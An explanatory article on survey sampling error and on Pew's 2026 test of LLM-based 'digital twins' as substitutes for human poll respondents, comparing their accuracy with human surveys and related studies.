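# Pew's test of AI "digital twins" as replacements for survey respondents

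## How surveys measure opinion, and the idea of AI respondents

An opinion survey questions a small part of a population to estimate what the whole population thinks. A synthetic survey instead puts the questions to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to instructions, called prompts. The prompt usually tells the LLM to answer as a particular person or kind of person. Each of these stand-ins is a synthetic respondent, and researchers call a set of them a silicon sample. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling and research organisation, published a test of this method on 30 September 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the synthetic answers estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

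The practice is still new, and a May 2026 task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, described synthetic responses as relatively uncommon. The report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), saw serious risks to validity in any use beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration. Interest is strong despite that advice. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), which is sceptical of the practice, counted several start-ups and hundreds of research papers.

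### How a few thousand people can describe a country

Pew's main source of American opinion data is a probability panel, a standing group of survey-takers chosen at random from the whole population. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of home addresses. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes a first survey and can then join the panel. People cannot volunteer to join. The panel has roughly 10,000 members, and many surveys include only about half of them.

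Pew Research Center invited 5,854 panelists to take a survey about AI in February 2026, and 5,119 answered. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. If Pew repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 1.6 points of the figure the same method would give if it reached every adult.

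A few thousand people are enough because chance errors tend to cancel out in a large random sample. A random draw may include slightly too many people who hold one opinion, but this imbalance tends to shrink as the sample grows. If a share *p* of the country would answer yes, the variance of a single answer (a measure of how much answers scatter) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the sample's percentage is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of respondents. The formula does not include the size of the country, so as long as the population is much larger than the sample, 5,000 people describe the United States about as precisely as they would describe Norway. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance of the sample's percentage, or about 1.4 points for 5,119 people who are evenly split. Pew's margin is a little wider because it allows for weighting.

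Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose women are 51% of adults but 60% of respondents. Each woman's answer then counts as 0.85 of an answer (51/60) and each man's as about 1.23 (49/40). Pew starts from each panelist's chance of selection and then adjusts the sample to population benchmarks. It has a lot to adjust for because most people it tries to recruit decline to join the panel or later drop out. The February response rate was 87% among people already on the panel, but 3% when those others are counted.

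Weighting cannot correct a difference between the sample and the population if the pollster has no benchmark for it or does not adjust for it. For example, people who join survey panels tend to be more civically engaged than people who don't. In a Pew comparison, all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points.

Pollsters publish two kinds of result from such a survey. A topline is the percentage of the whole sample that gives each answer. In the February survey, 13% said they get news from chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026) and 40% said AI would make society worse (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). A subgroup result covers only respondents who share some trait. In the same survey, young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, *How opinions and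 use of AI differ by age*, 2026). Subgroup results are less precise because *n* is the size of the subgroup, not the whole sample. With 500 people, the margin of error is above 4 points even before any weighting.

### Sampling error and systematic error

The margin of error covers only sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population. A survey can also have a systematic error, which pushes its estimates in one direction however many people take part. The turnout figures are an example: a panel twice as large, recruited in the same way, would have overstated turnout by about as much. The two errors combine in a standard formula:

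**expected squared error = (systematic error)² + variance / *n***

Only the variance term contains *n*. Suppose a country splits exactly 50–50 on a question. In percentage points, the variance of one answer is 50 × 50 = 2,500. One pollster's method has no systematic error, while another's reads 6 points too high, which adds 36 to the expected squared error at every sample size. The table gives the square root of the total, which is the typical miss in points.

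| Respondents | No systematic error | 6-point systematic error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

Polling a hundred people with the sound method gives a better estimate than polling a million with the skewed one. The larger poll has a tiny margin of error, so it looks more precise even though its estimate is worse.

To compare methods across many questions, researchers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in percentage points between the estimates and the true figures, regardless of direction. For example, Donald Trump won 47% of the vote in 2020. If one poll estimated 42% and another 49%, their errors were −5 and +2 points, and their mean absolute error was 3.5 points. A plain average of the errors would be −1.5 points, which would make the polls look more accurate than they were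 because the errors partly cancel.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) applies this measure to three probability panels and three opt-in polls, which are online polls of people who signed themselves up, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of rewards. Pew compared both types with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. The mean absolute error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in polls. Pew aimed for 5,000 adults in each of the six samples. At that size, chance alone produces an average error of well under a point, so nearly all of the gap is systematic. For instance, the opt-in polls overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by an average of 16 points.

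Researchers can check survey answers about votes and benefits against official records, but no such records exist for opinions, such as what people think of AI. Recht draws a related distinction between forecasting a ballot count, which will eventually exist, and measuring the share of voters who would back a candidate today, which is much less clearly defined. A test of synthetic respondents on opinion questions therefore usually has to treat a good human survey as the truth, even though that survey has errors of its own.

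### Why pollsters look for substitutes

Good surveys are expensive. A machine learning researcher writing in AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a 10-minute survey of 1,000 people. Fewer people respond than used to, so pollsters have to contact more people. Pew pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey, or about $56,000 for 5,119 respondents, before the costs of recruitment, postage and interviewers. According to *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026), rising costs have made high-quality polls scarcer relative to cheap opt-in ones.

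Opt-in polls have a particular problem with bogus respondents, who don't try to answer truthfully and only want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included four trap questions in a November 2024 opt-in poll of 11,114 people. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 18% answered yes to at least one trap question. Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything and often claim to be young or Hispanic, so they distort results most for those subgroups. Removing everyone who answered yes to a trap question improved the data somewhat. A seemingly stricter check, matching respondents to a file of registered voters, slightly increased error because it mostly removed honest people who had declined to give a name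 and address.

Some answers in opt-in polls already come from AI, without the pollster's consent. Zulkey (2024) reported in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that a third of online survey-takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Mercer classed only 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, but those were easy to spot, and subtler ones may have gone undetected. Fraud can also be automated. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the subject, Courtney Kennedy, who heads the organisation's methods work, imagines someone running five bot accounts that each complete 200 one-dollar surveys a day, earning $30,000 a month. The same scheme would earn about $22 on Pew's panel, which allows one account per person and sends out fewer than two surveys a month on average.

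According to Kennedy, opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on topline results such as presidential approval, and they go wrong mainly on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs. Still, a pollster choosing between an expensive panel and a cheap poll with fake respondents in it has a reason to try AI respondents, which cost almost nothing per answer.

### How an LLM answers a survey question

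An LLM estimates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. After "Can you come", "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. The program picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a survey question and its answer options, the LLM assigns a probability to each option, and the researcher either reads those probabilities directly or has the LLM generate an answer. Because the pick is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

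An LLM's answers depend on what the prompt contains besides the question. In the simplest approach, the prompt contains only the question, with no persona. Running it a thousand times produces a thousand answers, but their spread reflects the probabilities of one LLM, which are shaped by its training text. People who write on the internet are not a random sample of any country's population, and this approach doesn't correct for that.

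A demographic persona adds a short description, such as a woman of 60 who lives in Ohio, attends church and leans Republican. The researcher writes one persona for each person in a real, representative survey and collects an answer for each. In symbols, with *V* for the answer and *B* for a person's background, the estimate is

***P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*B*)**, summed over all backgrounds.

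The real survey supplies *P*(*B*), the mix of backgrounds in the country, and the LLM supplies *P*(*V* | *B*), the chance that someone with a given background gives a particular answer. Using the survey's mix corrects for the skewed mix of backgrounds in the training text, but it doesn't correct the LLM's mistakes about how a particular group, such as churchgoing Ohio women, answers. Those mistakes add systematic error to the estimate.

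The method and the term "silicon sample" come from Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI had released in 2020, the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". GPT-3 put Trump's share of the two-party vote at 43.2%, against 47.7% among the real participants. This error of 4.5 points compares with 1.3 for 2012 and 6.0 for 2020, for an average of about 3.9. GPT-3's predicted vote matched the participant's own in 85% to 89% of cases, but the backgrounds included party identification, which strongly predicts the vote. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and, in 2020, 53% for independents, barely better than chance. The 15,626 answers cost $75. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues later gave personas to ChatGPT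 in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data? The Perils of Large Language Models* (2024).

Argyle and colleagues claimed only that GPT-3's answers would follow the pattern of a group, not that it could imitate a specific individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a digital twin as an LLM combined with rich information about one person so that it mimics that person's behaviour. This information, or profile, can include the person's answers to dozens of earlier questions as well as age, race and party. Two churchgoing Republican women from Ohio would get nearly the same demographic persona but different twins, and in principle the twins could disagree where the women do.

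A richer profile can reduce systematic error, but generating more AI respondents does not, even though it is much cheaper. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested the effect of adding respondents for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the result. Raising the number of AI respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

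## How Pew built its digital twins and how close they came

Pew used Anthropic's LLM Claude Opus 4.6 to make AI copies, or "digital twins", of people who had taken its surveys. It had the twins answer poll questions for them and compared the results with the real ones. According to Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew wanted to know whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality polls, so the twins had to match a good human survey, not an official record or an election count.

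### From a panelist to a percentage

Each digital twin begins with a panelist's profile, and an appendix to Pew's report lists every variable the profiles contain. The profile of a retired teacher in Georgia who leans Republican, for example, can describe her views without including her name or street address. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew never exposes respondents' identifying information to any open, public AI tool.

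A fair test also leaves the answer that the twin has to predict out of the profile. If the profile includes the teacher's view of tariffs, the LLM only has to copy it. Closely related answers cause a milder form of this problem, since her view of tariffs on Chinese goods would nearly give away her view of tariffs in general. That may be acceptable if a pollster only wants to fill in a question she skipped. But a pollster who wants twins to replace next year's survey will often need answers on topics the panel has never been asked about, and a test with closely related answers in the profiles would overstate how well the twins could predict those.

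The profile then goes into a prompt, along with the survey question and an instruction to answer as that person. Pew printed its prompt text in another appendix. A simpler experiment by Verasight illustrates the next steps. It asked about approval of President Trump, with four options from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove" and a fifth for people who weren't sure. Verasight randomly reversed the order of the scale, prompted the LLM with each respondent's persona, and collected 1,500 answers.

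People and LLMs can both favour an option because of its place in the list. Reversing the scale for half the respondents roughly cancels this effect in the total. Pew Research Center (2026) used the size of such order effects as one of three measures of data quality when it tested ways to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in poll.

Finally, the researchers add up the answers. If each twin copies one respondent, they can give it that respondent's survey weight. The table shows how this works with four made-up panelists and a yes-or-no question.

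| Panelist | Weight | Panelist's answer | Twin's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| D | 1.1 | No | No |

The weights sum to 4. Among the people, A and C said yes, which gives (0.8 + 0.9)/4, or 42.5%. Among the twins, A and B said yes, which gives (0.8 + 1.2)/4, or 50%. The topline error is 7.5 points, even though half the twins gave the wrong answer, because the mistakes on B and C partly cancel. In symbols, with *w* for a person's weight, *y* for the person's answer and *t* for the twin's (1 for yes, 0 for no), the error is

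**Σ *w*(*t* − *y*) / Σ *w***, summed over all respondents.

Comparing the twins with the people they were modeled on reduces the effect of sampling error. If the sample happens to include too many retired people, the percentages for the twins and the real respondents both shift, usually in the same direction, so much of the shift cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing the twins with a separate poll of different people would mix the twins' mistakes with chance differences between the two samples.

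### How large an error is large?

Three of Pew's ordinary surveys from 2026 show how much chance error its human polls carry. The February figures come from the AI survey described earlier. The May figures come from Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) for a survey that began that month, and the June figures come from Pew's methodology for the survey that followed. The last column is calculated from the published margins.

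| Survey dates | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Average chance error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17–23 February | 5,119 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 26 May–1 June | 9,750 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 22–28 June | 3,488 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The last column is the fairer comparison for a mean absolute error, because most chance errors are much smaller than the margin of error. When chance errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 standard errors, or about 41% of the 1.96-standard-error margin. That percentage is a little high for most questions, because Pew's margin assumes an even split. On a question that splits 90–10, chance errors are only 60% as large as on an even split.

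The May survey had almost twice as many respondents as the February one, but its margin of error was only 0.2 points smaller. Without weighting, its 9,750 respondents would give a margin of about 1.0 points. Unequal weights raise it to 1.4 points, about the same as for 4,900 equally weighted people.

Verasight's average error with 5,000 AI respondents was 6.7 points, roughly ten times the chance error of a Pew survey. It was also larger than the 5.8-point error of opt-in polls against official benchmarks in Pew's 2023 comparison. But the two tests used different questions and measured error against different standards, so they don't establish that AI respondents are worse than opt-in polls.

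Pew's verdict on the twins' overall accuracy was clearly negative. Smith reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. When almost every twin gives the same answer but a sizeable minority of real people disagrees, the topline estimate is wrong.

Average errors from different tests can be hard to compare. If people split 60–40 on a question and their twins split 70–30, the error is 10 points on each option, so the average is also 10. If the question had three more options that no person and no twin chose, the average over all five would fall to 4 points, even though the twins would be no more accurate. A test that averages over options can therefore have a low average error if its questions have many rarely chosen options.

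An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across questions. A method that misses ten questions by 6 points each has the same average error as one that misses nine by 1 point and the tenth by 51. The second method would be more useful if a pollster could tell in advance which question would go wrong, but that usually requires surveying people.

### What the comparison can show

Pew used human polls as the standard, so the twins could at best match them. If a twin sample were closer to the truth than the human survey, the test would still count the difference as an error in the twin sample.

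The size of the poll's own error limits how much this could distort the result. The twins' average error is at least their average gap from the poll minus the poll's average error. If twins differed from a poll by 7 points on average, and the poll missed the truth by 2.6, like the probability panels in Pew's 2023 comparison, the twins would miss the truth by at least 4.4 points. A large gap is therefore good evidence against the twins. If the gap were only 3 points, though, the twins could be more accurate than the poll, so small gaps are hard to interpret.

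Election results can reveal errors in both synthetic data and real surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data and same-day polling averages with the results of 14 Senate races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while the polling averages missed it by 6.4. These are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. In a two-way race, the margin changes by twice as much as a candidate's vote share, so a candidate who gets 54% instead of 50% changes the margin by 8 points. The errors in vote share were roughly 4.2 and 3.2 points.

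The human polls were more accurate, but only by about one point of vote share, much less than the gap between synthetic and human answers in Verasight's opinion test. With only 14 races, one or two bad misses could account for much of that difference. Elections are also a favourable case for an LLM, because it can draw on plenty of published polling and past voting. But an average of several polls is harder to beat than a single poll.

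Pew's result applies most directly to American adults and one main LLM, though Pew also examined how the results changed with other models. It doesn't establish how well twins would work in other countries. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a commentary in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, describes a 2025 study of Chilean opinion data in which synthetic answers did very well on some trust questions, but accuracy varied a lot between questions and groups. Success on a few questions in one country is therefore weak evidence for the method in general. A better design might still work even if one set of profiles and one prompt failed.

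Even if the twins had been accurate, someone would still have to recruit and survey a panel, because twins of this kind are built from real people's answers to many questions. At best, they would let a pollster estimate an existing panel's answers to more questions without contacting it again. They would also share the panel's faults, such as having too many people who are active in civic life.

### Pew's interest in the result

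Pew has a policy against using synthetic respondents in its own polls. Deane writes that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. The twin experiment produced synthetic answers only to test them.

According to Deane, the policy lets Pew's researchers use AI to write analysis code, sort written answers into categories and collect data from websites. Pew is also experimenting with AI for early rounds of copy editing and for turning finished research into social media posts. People choose the topics and write the reports, and Pew promises to disclose any meaningful use of AI in a report's methodology section.

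Pew had taken this position before it published the test. In May 2026 Kennedy said that "polling is fundamentally about humans" (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). The same month, Pew warned that AI estimates can stereotype groups, be less accurate for Republican views than Democratic ones and understate disagreement, according to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*. The September report found several of the same problems. Pew's researchers may have been more alert to faults they expected, but the warnings may also have been right.

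Pew's financial interest is weaker than that of a company that sells interviews, because Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit that is also its main funder. Still, its reputation rests on polling real people, and it has spent years building a panel for that purpose. Companies that work with synthetic data have money at stake too. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* notes that some of these start-ups are already valued at around $1 billion.

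A pollster who wanted digital twins to fail could use thin profiles, a clumsy prompt or an unusually hard set of questions without falsifying anything. Publishing the prompt and the list of profile variables, as Pew did, is a safeguard against this because critics can look for weaknesses and try to do better. It also makes Pew's test easier to assess than the work of pollsters who keep their methods opaque. Dimock complains that opt-in pollsters often do this, which makes it hard to tell whether a good record comes from better modelling or educated guesses.

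As another safeguard, Morris and colleagues followed three mostly discouraging studies by building the strongest synthetic poll they could and comparing it with Verasight's human data. It reproduced the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions and failed on almost everything else. Verasight still has a stake in the result, but the study counters the objection that sceptical pollsters test only weak versions of the method.

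Academic research also raises doubts about AI respondents. Bisbee and colleagues compared answers from AI personas with those of real participants in the American National Election Studies. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* reports that 48% of the statistical relationships in the AI data differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of the ones that differed pointed the opposite way. The study used demographic personas instead of full profiles, so it doesn't directly test Pew's twins. Still, its findings make it unlikely that Pew's negative result is due only to Pew's preference for human polling, though the size of the error could depend on how Pew built its profiles and prompt.

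## Whether a twin answers like the person it copies

A long profile gives an LLM much more information about a person than a demographic persona does. Two research teams each built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews or hundreds of survey answers, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own. Both reported relative accuracy of 85% or more. Relative accuracy is the rate at which a twin matches a person's answers, divided by the rate at which that person repeats the same answers later.

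### The best results for twins

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour spoken interview about their lives. An AI interviewer used a script sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each transcript in a prompt and told it to answer as that person.

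The twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, behaviour and background. They gave the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a relative accuracy of 85%. Twins that had only demographic facts reached 71% by the same measure.

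Some of the survey questions were almost the same as questions in the interview. In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues dropped 27 such survey questions and rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a later version of the LLM that Pew used. On the remaining 150 questions, interview twins matched 69.4% of answers. Twins whose profiles contained survey answers instead of an interview matched 69.3%, and these twins are closer to Pew's. Twins with both matched 72.8%, and the participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Relative accuracy was 88% with either kind of profile and 92% with both.

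The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model for each question on about 840 other participants' answers to it. These models matched 72.6% of answers. The twins with both kinds of information did as well without any training on answers to the question.

However, the survey profiles did include answers to some closely related questions. Each prompt asked at most four questions and left only those out of the profile. The General Social Survey has seven questions about abortion in different circumstances, so when a twin was asked one of them, its profile always included the person's answers to at least three others. A pollster asking about a new topic wouldn't have such closely related answers to include.

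Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used a different kind of profile. They had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions over three sessions, mostly on personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They held back 88 questions from classic experiments on human judgement and a study of product prices, and built the twins from the rest. Participants answered the held-back questions again in a fourth session. The twins' accuracy was 72% and their relative accuracy 88%.

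Park and colleagues disclose that Park and two co-authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and that a third co-author holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. They haven't released the interviews, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't freely rebuild the twins. The Twin-2K-500 data are public, though.

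### What relative accuracy leaves out

The Twin-2K-500 figures imply how consistent people were. Since 72% divided by 88% is about 82%, the participants' two sets of answers must have scored about 82% against each other. That doesn't mean that 82% of the answers were identical, because the score gives partial credit on questions with a numerical scale:

**accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale)**

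If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step on a scale six steps long, so it scores 83%. Partial credit is sensible, since 6 is a better guess than 1, but it also rewards guesses that use no information. Toubia and colleagues found that random answers scored 59% on their questions. Dividing that by 82%, the score for people's own consistency, gives random guessing a relative accuracy of 72%. Measured from that baseline, the twins' 88% covers a little over half the distance to people's own consistency.

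Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, random answers score 62% on average, but a program that always answers 4 scores 71%. These figures don't carry over directly to Twin-2K-500, where many questions have only two options, but they show that a sensible constant guess can score well above random guessing.

For questions with separate categories, the equivalent is to give everyone the most common answer. Park and colleagues report how well this would have worked on the 132 of their questions that the public General Social Survey also asked in both 2022 and 2024. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages. The final column sets the score for this method at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%.

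| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer for everyone | 57.2% | 73% | 0% |
| Twins with demographics only | 58.6% | 74% | 6% |
| Twins with an interview | 68.2% | 87% | 51% |
| Twins with interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 91% | 68% |
| Same people two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic twins scored 74%, barely better than a method that ignores who the person is. The richer twins did well, achieving half to two-thirds of the possible improvement over that method. They capture real information about individuals, though less than "91% as accurate" suggests.

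An average over many questions also hides large differences between them. In the 2024 results, the twins matched 94% of answers about whether participants owned or rented their home, something the interviewer had asked them. They matched only 33% of answers about whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on space exploration. Pollsters are usually more interested in questions like the one about space exploration.

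People's own consistency isn't an upper limit on a twin's accuracy. Suppose a woman would say yes to a question 80% of the time. If her answers on two occasions are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 118% (80 ÷ 68). On questions that people answer inconsistently, a twin can have a relative accuracy close to 100% and still be well below the best possible prediction.

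### A harder test of the same twins

Four of the six people who built Twin-2K-500 later tested its twins on new material. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies and registered the plan for each in advance, so that they could not choose their measures after seeing the results. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article and attitudes to algorithms that screen job applicants. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one study, and their twins answered the same questions. *Science Advances* later published the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

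The main test used GPT-4.1 and compared full profiles with three simpler methods. Accuracy is the partial-credit score described above. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
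| --- | --- | --- |
| None, random answers without an LLM | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full profile with over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An LLM given no information about the person was almost as accurate as the full twin. The 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and hundreds of further answers raised it by another 0.2, a gain that could easily be chance. The longer profiles did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real answers, from 0.15 to 0.20, but this is still weak. At 0.20, a straight-line prediction from the twins' answers would explain 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

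Some of the weakness comes from the profiles rather than the LLM. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional model on the same profiles plus real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers. People's reactions to a particular article or job advert may be hard to predict from personality tests by any method. On correlation, the twins did about as well as a conventional model trained on 180 people's answers, which is useful if a researcher has no answers. On accuracy, they only matched a model trained on about 75 people's answers.

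The study also identified five ways in which the twins differed from people:

- **Too little individuality.** The full twins' answers were closer to those of the LLM with no personal information than to their own person's answers. The average distances were 17.5% and 25.2% of the scale.
- **Stereotyping.** The full twins were closer still to twins that had only demographic facts, at 13.2% of the scale. Most of what made one twin differ from another was its demographic group.
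- **Uneven accuracy across groups.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins were more likely than people to say that others can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising.
- **Too much knowledge and logic.** Twins showed perfect knowledge on questions that people often got wrong, and more often chose the answer that a textbook would call rational.

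In their revision, Park and colleagues repeated several of these checks on their own twins. Twins given only demographic facts agreed more often with an uninformed LLM (75% of the time) than with their own person (61%). When the interview and survey answers were added, twins agreed with the LLM 64% of the time and with their person 73%. These twins also agreed with their person slightly more often than with a prediction from demographics. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer information closed about half of the gap between demographic twins and people. It didn't reduce the twins' excess rationality, which appeared in games that participants played for money.

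The two studies therefore disagree about whether a long profile makes a twin answer like a specific individual, probably in large part because their profiles and questions differed. A life interview is directly relevant to many General Social Survey questions. Park and colleagues found that the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough evidence to infer it for about four in ten more. The Twin-2K-500 profiles consist largely of personality tests, and the new studies asked about topics far removed from those tests. Park's revision also used a newer LLM. Pollsters need to know how much a panelist's old answers reveal about the next survey's topic.

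### High accuracy with low correlation

Twins can be highly accurate even when their answers have almost no correlation with those of the people they copy. The General Social Survey asks whether people would approve of a police officer striking someone who had said vulgar and obscene things. In the 2024 results, twins matched 94% of the answers to this question, for a relative accuracy of 100%, but the correlation was −0.01. Almost everyone says no, so a twin that says no is nearly always right, but its answer doesn't help identify the few exceptions.

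The same thing can happen when answers vary more. In this invented example, five people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. One set of twins gives typical answers, and the other gives answers that are all too low.

| | Person's answer | "Typical" twin | "Low" twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Ella | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Average answer** | 5 | 5 | 3 |
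| **Accuracy** | | 87% | 67% |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

The typical twins are never more than a point off, so their accuracy is high. But the twins of Ann and Ella, who disagree most, give the same answer, and the twins of Ben and Dev, who agree, are two points apart. The low twins are always two points off, but their answers put all five people in the right order.

Peng and colleagues found a milder version of this in one of their studies, on how much people felt a lack of control. Replacing demographic facts with full profiles raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. The full twins were much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but only slightly better at predicting a person's actual answer.

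The correlation also depends on which answers are compared. In the Funhouse Mirrors study, each correlation compares different people's answers to one question. Park and colleagues' main correlations compare one person's scores on different measures, and these run much higher. A twin can do well on that test by giving high scores on the measures where most people score high. In five games about sharing money, for example, the interview twins' correlation was 0.48 when Park and colleagues compared each person's choices across games. It fell to 0.11 when they compared different people within each game, against 0.44 for the participants' own choices two weeks apart. So 0.48 would badly overstate how well the twins predicted who was generous, though they were far better at telling people apart on survey questions.

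### Matching individuals and matching the public

Pollsters mostly want toplines, and a twin sample can get a topline right even if many of its twins are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If 1,000 twins answer a yes-or-no question with 70% accuracy, the topline is exactly right when the 300 mistakes split evenly between yes and no, and 30 points off when they all go the same way.

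Better guesses about individuals can make the topline worse. Suppose 60% of the public would answer yes and the profiles contain nothing relevant to the question. The best guess for each person is yes, which is right 60% of the time, but then every twin says yes and the topline is 100%. If each twin instead said yes at random with a probability of 60%, the topline would be about right in a large sample, but individual accuracy would drop to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking a model to predict each person's most likely answer is therefore a poor way to estimate a percentage.

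On some questions in Twin-2K-500, the twins' errors clearly lean one way. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. At least 41% of the twins must therefore have answered differently from the person they copied, almost all by accepting a vaccine that the person refused. On another question, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the LLM's answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have, and that it may be poor at expressing conservative views.

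Experts would have trouble correcting for errors like these because they don't know where to expect them. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five experiments for humans and for twins. The human effect fell within the margin of error of the experts' average prediction in all five experiments, but the twins' effect did so in only two.

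Across all 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The average answer of *n* randomly chosen people typically misses the population average by 1/√*n* standard deviations, which is 0.32 for 10 people. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins estimated the average about as precisely as a survey of 10 people would. Each study had hundreds of twins, but adding more wouldn't have helped because the error was systematic.

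Park and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of accuracy. For the 132 questions above, the researchers measured how far the twins' percentages were from the participants' using total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to make the two sets of percentages identical. On a yes-or-no question, this equals the topline error. They also calculated the distance between the participants' percentages and those from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had interviewed different people two years earlier.

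| Source of the estimate | Distance from participants' percentages (points) | Individual answers matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 General Social Survey | 7.1 | 56.3% |
| Twins with interview and survey answers | 10.6 | 71.8% |
| Twins with an interview | 12.5 | 68.2% |
| Twins with survey answers | 14.4 | 68.0% |
| Twins with demographics only | 24.4 | 58.6% |
| Same people two weeks later | 2.0 | 78.8% |

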